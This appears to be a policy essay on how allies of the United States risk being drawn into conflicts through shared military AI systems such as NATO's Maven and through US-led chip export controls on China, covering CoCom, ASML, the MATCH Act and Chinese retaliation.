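NATO's Maven Smart System reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network, so commanders may use it in real missions as well as exercises. It had more than 10,000 users by the time its director, US Colonel Arnel David, spoke to SIGNAL Media for *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.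 In July, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал relayed a Times report that NATO was using Maven to track Russian troops.

American forces have their own Maven, which every US combatant command uses, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The difference between the NATO and American systems matters to a junior ally because NATO goes to war only if all its members agree, while the United States can act alone. Yet the American general who leads Allied Command Operations also commands American forces in Europe. If data can pass from one system to the other, an ally needs conditions on the data that still apply after the transfer.

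Germany and France are part of NATO's command but have not adopted Maven for their own forces. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads Germany's cyber command, ruled out giving a company's staff access to national military data. France has developed its own service, Arcadia.

### What AUKUS Pillar II has produced

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021. Its first pillar is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers joint work on other military technology, including AI, and its list of priorities grew from four areas to eight in 2022. According to War on the Rocks, few people inside or outside government would claim that Pillar II has delivered what was promised early on.

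In May 2026 the three governments announced Pillar II's first "signature project", equipment for uncrewed underwater vehicles. Britain will lead the development of two sensors and a device that can affect a target without an explosion, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*. All three navies are due to receive them from 2027. Shephard Media's *Five years on* notes that the project has funding and a delivery date, but that the governments have not announced what comes next. In December the Australian think tank ASPI still judged, in *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), that Pillar II had set up useful mechanisms and now had to produce results.

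The partners also tested more than 40 technologies off California in October. The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems* reports that the trials included live-fire strikes and built on three years of work on common command and control. The US Navy did not name the technologies or say which might enter service. If the common network works, a British sensor on an Australian vehicle could identify a submarine for an American commander. Pillar II would then raise the same questions as Maven, but with three members instead of 32 and probably less time for any of them to object.

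Allies have less access to the machines that train such systems. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which opens the Energy Department's supercomputers to outside partners. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) notes that the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, all American. The executive order includes a sentence about exploring cooperation with foreign partners "to the extent appropriate". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing* takes this as a warning that Australia may invest billions in joint technology and still need American permission to train its models.

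Five American technology companies own most of the world's AI compute, so Sofi goes too far in claiming that the necessary computing power exists almost only in Energy Department laboratories. Amazon is building a top-secret cloud for Australia that should open in 2027. Sofi's narrower complaint about the lack of an agreed procedure is sound, because without one an ally has to negotiate every project separately. In September Britain and the United States announced a defence partnership on AI and autonomy, but the aims described in Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) concern systems that work together, not computing time. Allies that cannot train their own military models are more likely to fill a shared network with American ones.

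### Data for a strike the ally did not choose

An ally usually shares intelligence for a particular purpose, and the patron may later find another use for it. Britain faced this problem in the Caribbean, where for years it had helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of carrying drugs. The Coast Guard stopped the boats and arrested the crews. In September 2025 American forces began destroying such boats instead, and by 11 November they had killed 76 people. Bertrand (2025) reported for CNN in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* that Britain had stopped sharing this intelligence more than a month earlier. Her sources said British officials considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit.

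The report that Britain stopped sharing some intelligence with the US over its Caribbean strikes is credible, although neither government has formally confirmed it. According to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*, Downing Street did not deny the report, and a British spokesperson refused to discuss intelligence matters. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the report false without explaining why. Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence for the strikes.

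The Dutch restrictions are better documented because the heads of both intelligence services described them on the record. In October 2025 they told the newspaper Volkskrant that they were sharing less with the United States and working more closely with European services (DutchNews, *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US*, 2025). Himes and Castro (2025), two members of the US House of Representatives, wrote that the reduction included intelligence on Russia. But in 2026 the head of Dutch military intelligence still described the relationship with the United States as strong, Deutsch reported for Reuters.

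These cases show that allies can notice a new use of their intelligence and stop supplying it. Nobody has shown that British intelligence led to a particular strike, and Britain did not become a party to any conflict. British officials knew what they were sending to the task force in Florida and could read about the strikes in the news, while an officer who sends thousands of radar tracks a day into a fused picture would find it much harder to tell which tracks helped select a target.

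### Decisions faster than a parliament

Some governments need their parliament's approval to send forces into combat. A missile launcher may stay in one place for ten minutes, so finding it quickly helps only if someone can also decide quickly. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who runs the AI work on NATO's Maven, told SIGNAL Media that machines should communicate directly and that people "can only get involved when they have to".

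The best precedent, which predates this kind of AI, is NATO's surveillance flights over Turkey in early 2003, before and during the US invasion of Iraq. The crews included Germans, but the German government called the flights routine and did not ask parliament to vote. Germany's constitutional court ruled in May 2008, five years after the flights ended, that the government should have asked, because the crews could easily have become involved in fighting. Because the shared surveillance system was already in place, the government was able to take part before parliament could decide whether it should.

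Even so, the court blamed the government's choice, and the aircraft had left the government enough time to act. Countries usually debate openly for days or weeks before entering a war, however fast the software then selects targets. Governments have also long authorised air defence crews in advance to react within minutes, and German law lets the government deploy forces in an emergency and seek parliament's approval afterwards. There is no known case in which a targeting system's speed took a country into war before its parliament could vote.

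AI that proposes targets faster could weaken an ally's veto over individual targets. Suppose the ally's legal adviser needs 15 minutes to check each proposal. One post, staffed around the clock, can handle 96 a day. If a new model raises the number of proposals from 80 to 400 a day, the ally needs five such posts. Without them, it will be tempted to approve whole categories of target in advance, and its veto would then cover fewer of the decisions that could involve it in an unlawful strike.

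### Forces that cannot operate without the patron

The American military's AI chief says Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" of its data systems. NATO trained staff from its rapid reaction force on Maven before a 2026 exercise with about 10,000 people from 11 countries, according to NRDC-ITA (2026), the headquarters involved. A government whose forces can no longer plan without Maven may join the patron's war to keep access to it.

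A country that supplies military information can quickly use it as leverage, as Ukraine learned in March 2025. After a public argument between Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy in late February, the United States stopped military aid and intelligence sharing. Just Security called the loss of warnings about Russian attacks the most serious consequence, because Ukraine used them to activate air defences, move equipment and sound sirens. It was unclear whether any warnings still got through. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Washington agreed on 11 March to resume support, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire. Tulsi Gabbard, the US intelligence chief, confirmed the next day that sharing had restarted, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* (2025).

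Carleton University's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine* treats the pause in intelligence sharing as a use of leverage. The timing supports that reading, but the United States had also stopped sending weapons, so the pause may not have been decisive. Ukraine also had no defence treaty with the United States and was already fighting for its survival, and Washington pushed it towards a ceasefire rather than into a war. Still, a patron that can change a partner's position on a ceasefire within two weeks might also influence its position on joining a war.

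The worry returned in October 2026, when Ukraine reported that Starshield, a military satellite service that uses SpaceX's Starlink network, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use interceptor drones. According to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop attacking Russian refineries. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decided on any limits, but Trump denied setting any.

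Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, sought to reassure Europeans that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off remotely. Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026) rightly notes that this is the seller's assurance, not an independent technical finding. Colonel David's description supports it, though, because he says NATO runs the software on its own servers and controls every update. The system can also use models from different suppliers, including the French company Mistral. If all this is accurate, NATO would still have working software after a quarrel with Washington, though it would gradually go out of date. But NATO could lose American satellite data immediately, and Maven is much less useful without good data.

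The 2026 war with Iran is evidence that allies who depend on American military technology do not always follow the United States into war. European allies relied on American intelligence, weapons and software when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, but NATO was still reluctant to join. Deutsch reported that Trump threatened to leave the alliance over this, which shows that the allies were able to refuse but that refusing can put the alliance at risk.

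### Data centres and bases as targets

An enemy may attack whatever helps its opponent fight, including buildings in a country that has not joined the war. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had begun their assault on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres. Amazon confirmed that drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that one landing nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Uptime Institute, a data-centre organisation, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

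Amazon runs its Emirati region as three separate zones so that customers can switch if one fails, but the drones knocked out two of them. The strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery services failed.

Iran's reason for the strikes is less certain than the damage they caused. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026), an unsigned summary, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military uses Amazon's cloud to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. American military officials did not disclose whether the strikes affected any operations,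 so outsiders cannot check whether the Bahrain site mattered to the military.

The data centres probably did not bring the war to the Gulf. Iran was already attacking the Emirates and other neighbours, and Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. Iran might have hit both countries even if Amazon had never built there. But the data centres gave Iran more targets and a way to disrupt the daily lives of people with no part in the war. A government that hosts American computing on the scale of the Abu Dhabi campus should therefore include air defence in the cost of hosting it.

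This is the closest case here to entrapment, because the Gulf states were attacked in a war that the United States and Israel started. But being attacked is different from joining a war, and the main cause of the attacks was the Gulf states' wider military connection with the United States. Shared AI adds to a danger that allies already faced. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States put its forces on alert, including those at a communications station in Western Australia, without first telling the Australian government. In a nuclear war, that station would have been an obvious Soviet target.

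### A radar in somebody else's war

Suppose the United States is fighting a war that Japan has not joined. For years a Japanese radar has supplied data to American forces so that both countries can detect missiles early. An American targeting model now combines a track from this radar with a satellite image, and an American commander uses the result to sink a ship.

Japan is not entrapped merely because its data helped, since its forces are not fighting and it can end the feed. It may be entangled if an agreement obliges it to keep the radar connected. It is also entangled, though less so, if ending the feed would mean losing American missile warnings. The government could then refuse to help in the war, but doing so would leave Japan's own cities less safe.

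Whether Japan is legally complicit depends on whether the strike was lawful and what Japan knew. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another commit an unlawful act if it knows the circumstances and the same obligation binds both. If the ship was a warship and the United States was lawfully defending itself or another country, Japan did not assist an unlawful act. But the strike may have been unlawful if the ship was an unarmed boat whose crew the navy could have arrested. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* argues that after 20 publicised strikes on boats, no government that supplied relevant intelligence could plead ignorance. The argument depends on those strikes being illegal. Most international lawyers who have commented believe they were, but the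 Trump administration maintains that they were lawful attacks in an armed conflict.

Small changes to the story lead to different answers.

| What changes | Entrapped? | Entangled? | Complicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar data only help an American base shoot down incoming missiles | No | Only if Japan must keep the feed running | Unlikely, unless the war itself is unlawful |
| Japan learns of repeated unlawful strikes and keeps sending data | No, because it could stop | Only if Japan must keep the feed running | Probably, if the data contributed |
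| An agreement forbids Japan to end the feed | Not yet | Yes | The agreement would not excuse help with an unlawful strike |
| The enemy bombs the radar and Japan fights back | Yes, if it would otherwise have stayed out | Possibly | Depends on its earlier help |

AI complicates the question of what a country knew about how its data was used. When a system combines data from several countries, it can hide whose data led to a target, which makes a real contribution harder to prove. But a well-designed system can also record every source it used. Japan would then be able to find out how its radar data had been used, and it would be harder for Japan to claim that it had not known.

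Lawyers disagree about whether supplying targeting data makes a state a party to the war. In practice, the enemy's judgement may matter more. Western governments gave Ukraine intelligence for years, and Russia protested but did not treat this as a reason to bomb their territory. Iran, however, did attack its neighbours in 2026.

### Caveats, data conditions and separate modes

A national caveat is a government's limit on what its forces may do in an allied operation. In Afghanistan, Germany mostly kept its troops in the north. In 2011 it withdrew its crews from NATO surveillance aircraft to keep them out of the Libya campaign, which the alliance carried out without them. Caveats work well for people and aircraft because a government can order its own soldiers to stay behind.

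An ally that shares military AI has less control over the campaign itself. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, NATO governments could object to targets, and France blocked several. But the United States flew some of its missions outside the NATO chain of command, where its allies had less say. A patron that runs its own targeting system could similarly use data it has already received from an ally while giving that ally less say over the targets.

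Data-use conditions address this gap. Lubecke describes how a country can mark an image "not for targeting" so that Maven keeps it out of the software officers use to select targets. The condition is cryptographically attached to the image, which is better than a written promise because it doesn't depend on an officer remembering it. An ally could test this by adding a harmless marked image and asking its own staff to look for it among the targeting material.

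The tag is less reliable once people or models have used the image to produce something new. An analyst who has seen a launcher in a marked photograph can order an unmarked photograph of the same place. The tag's reliability also depends on who administers the system. In NATO's Maven, alliance personnel set the rules, but an ally that sends data to a purely American system has to trust American administrators. According to Just Security, even diplomatic assurances probably would not lower the legal risk enough when the patron has announced that it will continue unlawful strikes. Britain seems to have reached the same conclusion, since it reportedly stopped supplying the intelligence.

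Separate operating modes would let an ally stay connected for only some purposes. In a warning mode, Japan's radar data could trigger alarms and guide missile defences but could not enter the software that proposes attacks. A national mode would let Japanese forces keep operating with their own data if either government broke the connection. Germany and France have gone further by keeping their own forces off Maven, while NATO's headquarters use it. This gives them independence, but they have to ensure their national systems can still exchange data with Maven quickly. NATO may also get more choice of supplier. For air command and control, it is testing products from the American companies Palantir and Anduril and the French company Athea before selecting one, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*.

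The system's starting mode strongly affects how easily an ally can stay out of a war. If the system normally allows targeting, an ally that wants to stay out has to withdraw during a crisis, when the patron will see any withdrawal as desertion. If it normally runs in warning mode, the patron has to ask for more, and the ally's government has a reason to consult parliament before it answers. Allies should negotiate the starting mode in peacetime, when a cautious setting looks like ordinary procedure.

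These measures offer little protection against an enemy attack, because Iran cannot tell from outside whether a server in Bahrain is marked "not for targeting". A host government can reduce the danger by keeping military work out of data centres that also serve banks and hospitals, and by spreading essential civilian services across widely separated sites. Even if the enemy does not believe the work is separate, an attack on one building would do less harm to everyone else.

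## Joining an ally's export controls against a third country

An ally that makes something the United States wants to keep from China risks Chinese retaliation if it stops selling it. China has mostly used trade restrictions against American allies, whereas Iran sent drones against Gulf states whose territory supported American forces. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, make machines that Chinese factories need to produce advanced chips. If they stop selling them, their companies lose one of their largest markets and China may retaliate. If they keep selling, they anger the United States, which protects them and may impose its own rules on their companies.

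### Why one hold-out can defeat a control

A control fails if the buyer can get the same product elsewhere. The Dutch government can decide alone whether to restrict extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. But both ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make the most capable machines of the previous generation, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. These are called immersion machines because they shine the light through a thin layer of water.

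Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country earns 10 units by selling immersion machines to China. If only one stops, the other picks up half of its orders and earns 15, and neither gains any security. If both stop, China's armed forces fall behind, which is worth 12 units of security to each. The Dutch result comes first in each cell.

| | Japan refuses to sell | Japan sells |
|---|---|---|
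| Netherlands refuses to sell | 12, 12 | 0, 15 |
| Netherlands sells | 15, 0 | 10, 10 |

Both countries do better if both refuse to sell than if both sell. But each does better by selling, whatever the other does, so without outside pressure they both sell.

The patron can change this by penalising sales. A penalty of 4 is enough to sustain an existing agreement, because a country that breaks it gets 11 instead of 12. But it isn't enough to start one, because while the other country is still selling, a seller gets 6 after the penalty and would get nothing by refusing. Only a penalty above 10 makes refusal the better choice regardless of what the other country does. A patron that can't impose a penalty that large therefore has to persuade both suppliers to stop selling at the same time.

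China can press the two allies to keep selling. If it imposes a penalty of 3 on each country that refuses, each gets 9 if both refuse and 10 if both sell. The two allies would then be better off without the control, even if the patron still wanted it.

### How CoCom worked

The United States and six allies began operating the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in January 1950. NATO could not match the Soviet bloc's troop numbers, so it relied on better technology. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that this strategy also committed the alliance to controlling exports of that technology.

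CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for the US Congress, describes its three lists, which covered weapons, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with possible military uses. A company that wanted to sell a listed machine to Poland, then in the Soviet bloc, needed an exception, and officials from the member countries considered such requests every week in Paris. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block another's sale or keep a product off the lists.

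At first, US aid gave Western Europe a strong reason to join Washington's export controls. In 1949 Washington gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to only $1.8 billion. A US law required ending aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc, but Washington never cut off aid under it and sometimes approved exceptions to avoid doing so. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid it received from Washington.

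The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by mid-1958. Britain helped to loosen the embargo in May 1957, when it announced that it would no longer follow the members' policy of applying stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union. The other members soon did the same.

The United States had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo, but its allies could see that it also asked for exceptions more often than any other member. American requests accounted for 500 of the 1,035 exceptions that CoCom approved in 1978. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* suggests an innocent reason, that American companies led the market in computers, which were among the most frequently listed goods.

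CoCom's effect is hard to judge. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, cite a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. They think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb foreign technology probably mattered more. China is much better at absorbing foreign technology, so the same controls should delay it less today.

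### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the end of CoCom

A government can join an export control and still fail to enforce it. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers precisely. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as a simpler model.

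The affair became public in 1987, after American analysts had linked the machines to quieter Soviet submarines. The submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so the sale was probably not the only cause. But NATO relied on hearing those submarines, while the sale of the first group of machines had brought in about $17 million.

A Japanese court gave two executives suspended prison sentences and fined Toshiba Machine a small amount. Japan also tightened its export control law. In Washington, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years, and the parent company Toshiba from most US government contracts. These sanctions showed that the United States could punish a foreign company directly if it thought the company's own government had been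 too lenient.

CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and no named target country. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it is far looser than CoCom. Each government decides for itself which exports to allow, and no member can veto another's sale. Adding a product to the control list requires every member's consent. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that this can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Russia has blocked important additions. Governments that want to control chipmaking machines have therefore had to use their own national rules.

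### Machines for making chips

In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence to persuade them not to let ASML send EUV machines to China. The restrictions have since expanded to older machines and other kinds of equipment.

| Date | Government | What the new rule covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Advanced chips, the equipment to make them, and help from Americans to advanced Chinese chip factories |
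| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's newer immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards |
| October 2023 | United States | ASML's older NXT:1970i and 1980i, if bound for advanced Chinese factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same two older machines, now under Dutch licences |
| December 2024 | United States | Much foreign-made equipment that contains American chips |
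| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and testing equipment, and related software |

Lind and Mastanduno observed the same growth in CoCom's control list, and argue that a longer list is harder to enforce and gives suppliers more reason to defect.

The delay between the American rules and the allied ones weakened the controls. Japan's rules took effect nine months after the American ones and the Dutch rules eleven months after, so Chinese factories could keep buying from both countries in the meantime. According to CSIS, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies sold more than before while their governments prepared the restrictions.

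The United States does not have to wait for an ally's consent, because under the foreign direct product rule it claims authority over products made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Suppose a South Korean company builds an etching machine at home and sells it to a Chinese factory. The machine never enters the United States, but it may contain a chip made with American tools. According to CSIS, the December 2024 version of the rule can cover a machine with any amount of American-origin circuitry, and the definition of such circuitry includes practically every chip in the world.

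The December rule exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. South Korea was not among them, though it could hope for an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls. The prospect of an exemption gives an ally a reason to write its own rules, because its own officials then decide on the licences. After the Dutch government took over licensing for the two older immersion machines in 2024, ASML applied in The Hague instead of Washington. Control over licensing may matter more to a Dutch minister than the number of machines involved, since a national authority can still approve an export that Washington would refuse.

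### What allies' laws allow

The rest of the gap between American and allied controls has to do with law and political will. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) compares the legal powers of several governments.

| Kind of control | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| On listed products | Yes, including rules for China alone | Yes, but without naming China | Yes, but without naming China |
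| On named buyers | Yes, including Chinese chip companies | Only through EU sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| On a particular use | Includes making advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction, military use and cyber surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and military use |
| On services | Includes help to advanced Chinese chip factories | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |
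| On products made abroad | Yes | No meaningful equivalent | No meaningful equivalent |

In 2023, the Netherlands could require a licence to export an immersion lithography machine, but it had no general power to ban sales to a named Chinese company or to stop Dutch engineers from advising one. The European Union could not order its members to follow the Dutch example. It can impose sanctions, but only if all its governments agree.

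Controls on a list of products are also easy to get around. In 2019 Japan required individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan had no rule for products made abroad.

Still, CSIS doesn't think weak laws fully excuse the delay. The Dutch government used an existing article of EU law and the Japanese government used a 1949 act, so both could have acted sooner. CSIS leaves open whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of will in the two countries caused the delay.

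Servicing is the most disputed gap between American and allied controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that three American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. CSIS had earlier mentioned an allegation that the Dutch government let ASML's servicing licence lapse. If so, the lapse can't have stopped all servicing, because American lawmakers were still trying to end it in 2026. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a servicing ban, unlike a sales ban, would affect machines that China bought years ago.

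### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, US agencies would have to identify the equipment and factories it covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching restrictions. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version allows up to 90 more days under certain conditions. After that, the Commerce Department would itself have to apply American controls to the allies' equipment.

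The MATCH Act's sponsors think the present arrangement is unfair. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts complains that controls weaker than America's put "American companies last". His complaint is strong in the case of Tokyo Electron, which competes with American makers of deposition and etching machines. It hardly applies to lithography, because no American company makes a machine that could replace ASML's.

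China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026. The US bill covers certain machines and factories, so ASML would not necessarily lose all of those sales. But the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the restrictions would make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. This is plausible, because a Chinese factory that can't buy or repair Dutch machines has to back a domestic maker, though Dassen has an obvious interest in saying so.

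The Dutch government objects to the method as well as the cost. A foreign ministry spokesperson calls measures that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma said on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Germany has also objected. The German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, so if ASML lost sales, Germany would lose jobs too.

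These objections have won one concession so far. The bill no longer bans servicing outright, but companies would need American permission. The effect of this change depends largely on how Washington would treat their applications, since an earlier version required officials to refuse them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

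If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027, and a full extension would end on 17 August. Either date would leave little time to negotiate over dozens of machine types. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* adds that BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements and has sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. The deadline could therefore pass because American officials were unprepared, and the allies would face the consequences.

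### What Chinese retaliation has cost

China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, warned that his country "won't just swallow" Dutch controls. Some of China's past measures against American allies did not concern chips.

| Ally | What it had done | What China restricted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2016–17 | Agreed to host an American missile-defence system | Group tours, Korean entertainment and the retailer Lotte's shops in China | Chinese visits fell from 8.1 million to 4.2 million in a year; one Korean institute put the loss at $7.5 billion |
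| Australia, 2020 | Called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, two years after excluding Huawei from its 5G network | Barley, wine, coal, beef and lobster | Wine exports to China almost disappeared, though coal and barley mostly found other buyers |
| Japan and the Netherlands, 2023 | Adopted controls on chip machines | Gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, for buyers in every country | Chinese exports of both metals stopped in August 2023, then resumed under licence |
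| Netherlands, 2025 | Took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker | Chips from Nexperia's factory in China | Carmakers on several continents cut production; Honda expected to lose about 150 billion yen |

China announced export restrictions on gallium and germanium three days after the Dutch government published its export rules for chipmaking machines. It denied singling out any country, but it was probably responding more to American controls than to Dutch ones. China then produced nearly all the world's gallium, so even a delay in issuing export licences worried manufacturers. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned Japan that further limits on chipmaking machines could lead China to cut off Japanese carmakers' supply of critical minerals.

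So far, China's retaliatory measures have usually hurt particular industries badly but the whole economy much less. China also has a reason to spare ASML, the Dutch company whose machines it still wants to buy. That reason would disappear if the United States stopped the remaining sales, so the Dutch government would be right to expect harsher retaliation after a complete ban than it got after the partial one.

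### Entrapment or the price of an alliance?

Trade retaliation is far less severe than war, but Snyder's test for entrapment, whether the ally shares the interests at stake, can still help to assess it.

Dutch officials shared at least some of the American concern. In an internal memo in October 2020, the Dutch defence ministry warned that exporting advanced chip technology would make a NATO country more likely to one day face advanced weapons made with that technology. The ministry also stressed that the United States, the country's most important security partner, had asked the Netherlands not to export EUV machines. Both shared interest and fear of abandonment therefore seem to have influenced the decision. The government could have refused, and it chose which machines to control. The lost sales and retaliation that followed were ordinary burdens of belonging to an alliance.

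Allies' interests overlap less than they did in the Cold War. The Soviet army threatened West Germany directly, but for most European governments today the immediate danger is Russia rather than China. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the United States has more security at stake in competition with China than its partners do, while Europe and East Asia have more to lose in trade. A Dutch minister can believe that China's army should not have the best chips and still doubt that repairing an old chipmaking machine in China makes much difference to Dutch safety.

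The MATCH Act would come closer to entrapment. If Washington overrode a Dutch refusal, the Netherlands could suffer Chinese retaliation for a policy it had opposed and could have blocked under CoCom. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop the bill. This public opposition might persuade China to blame Washington instead, but China could still retaliate against the Netherlands because ASML would be the company refusing the orders.

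The United States gains from a slower Chinese chip industry without losing any sales of lithography machines. It could share the burden with the Netherlands by offering secure access to American models or a promise of joint action if China retaliates. None of the accounts of the bill mentions an offer of this kind.

### When Washington changes course

An ally that gives up sales also relies on the patron keeping its own restrictions. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, and that summer it allowed the sales again in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would permit sales of the much more powerful H200. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis on the idea of blocking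 European machines while American companies sell AI chips: "It’s not right, it doesn’t make any sense."

The Nexperia dispute gave Dutch politicians another reason for suspicion. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to subsidiaries in which they held at least half the shares, and Nexperia's Chinese owner was on the list. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia the next day. It denied acting under American pressure and said it feared that the company's chief executive was moving technology to China. But court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to be replaced before Nexperia could get an exemption. In November the United States suspended the new rule for a year as part of a truce with China, but by then European carmakers had already been forced to search for replacement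 chips.

The Trump administration argues that selling China somewhat older chips, while withholding the best ones, keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and takes customers away from Huawei. A better reason to treat chips and lithography machines differently is that a chip adds a fixed amount of computing power and better chips soon surpass it, while a lithography machine can help make chips for decades. A government can therefore consistently sell chips and refuse to sell the machines.

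This argument would persuade allies more easily if American policy had been steady. Dutch officials cannot tell whether the next exception to the controls will reflect a judgement about the technology or a concession in trade talks. Even a sensible sale of H200 chips provides China with computing power that the Dutch gave up revenue to deny it.

By December 2026 the complaint had lost some of its force. Eastland reports that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. The defence bill was also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Besides binding the allies, the MATCH Act would, according to ChinaTalk, write the existing machine controls into law, so no president could drop them alone.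 Even an ally that dislikes the bill could then rely more on the United States to keep those controls. It would have no such assurance about the H200, which is less powerful than a Blackwell chip and so falls outside the AI Overwatch Act's ban.

### Why allies could differ over Huawei

The United States first pressed its allies over what they bought from Huawei, not what they sold to it. From 2018 it urged them to keep the Chinese company out of their 5G mobile networks, because China might use it to spy on the networks or disrupt them. In March 2019 the American ambassador, Richard Grenell, warned Germany in writing that the United States could share less intelligence with it if it used Huawei.

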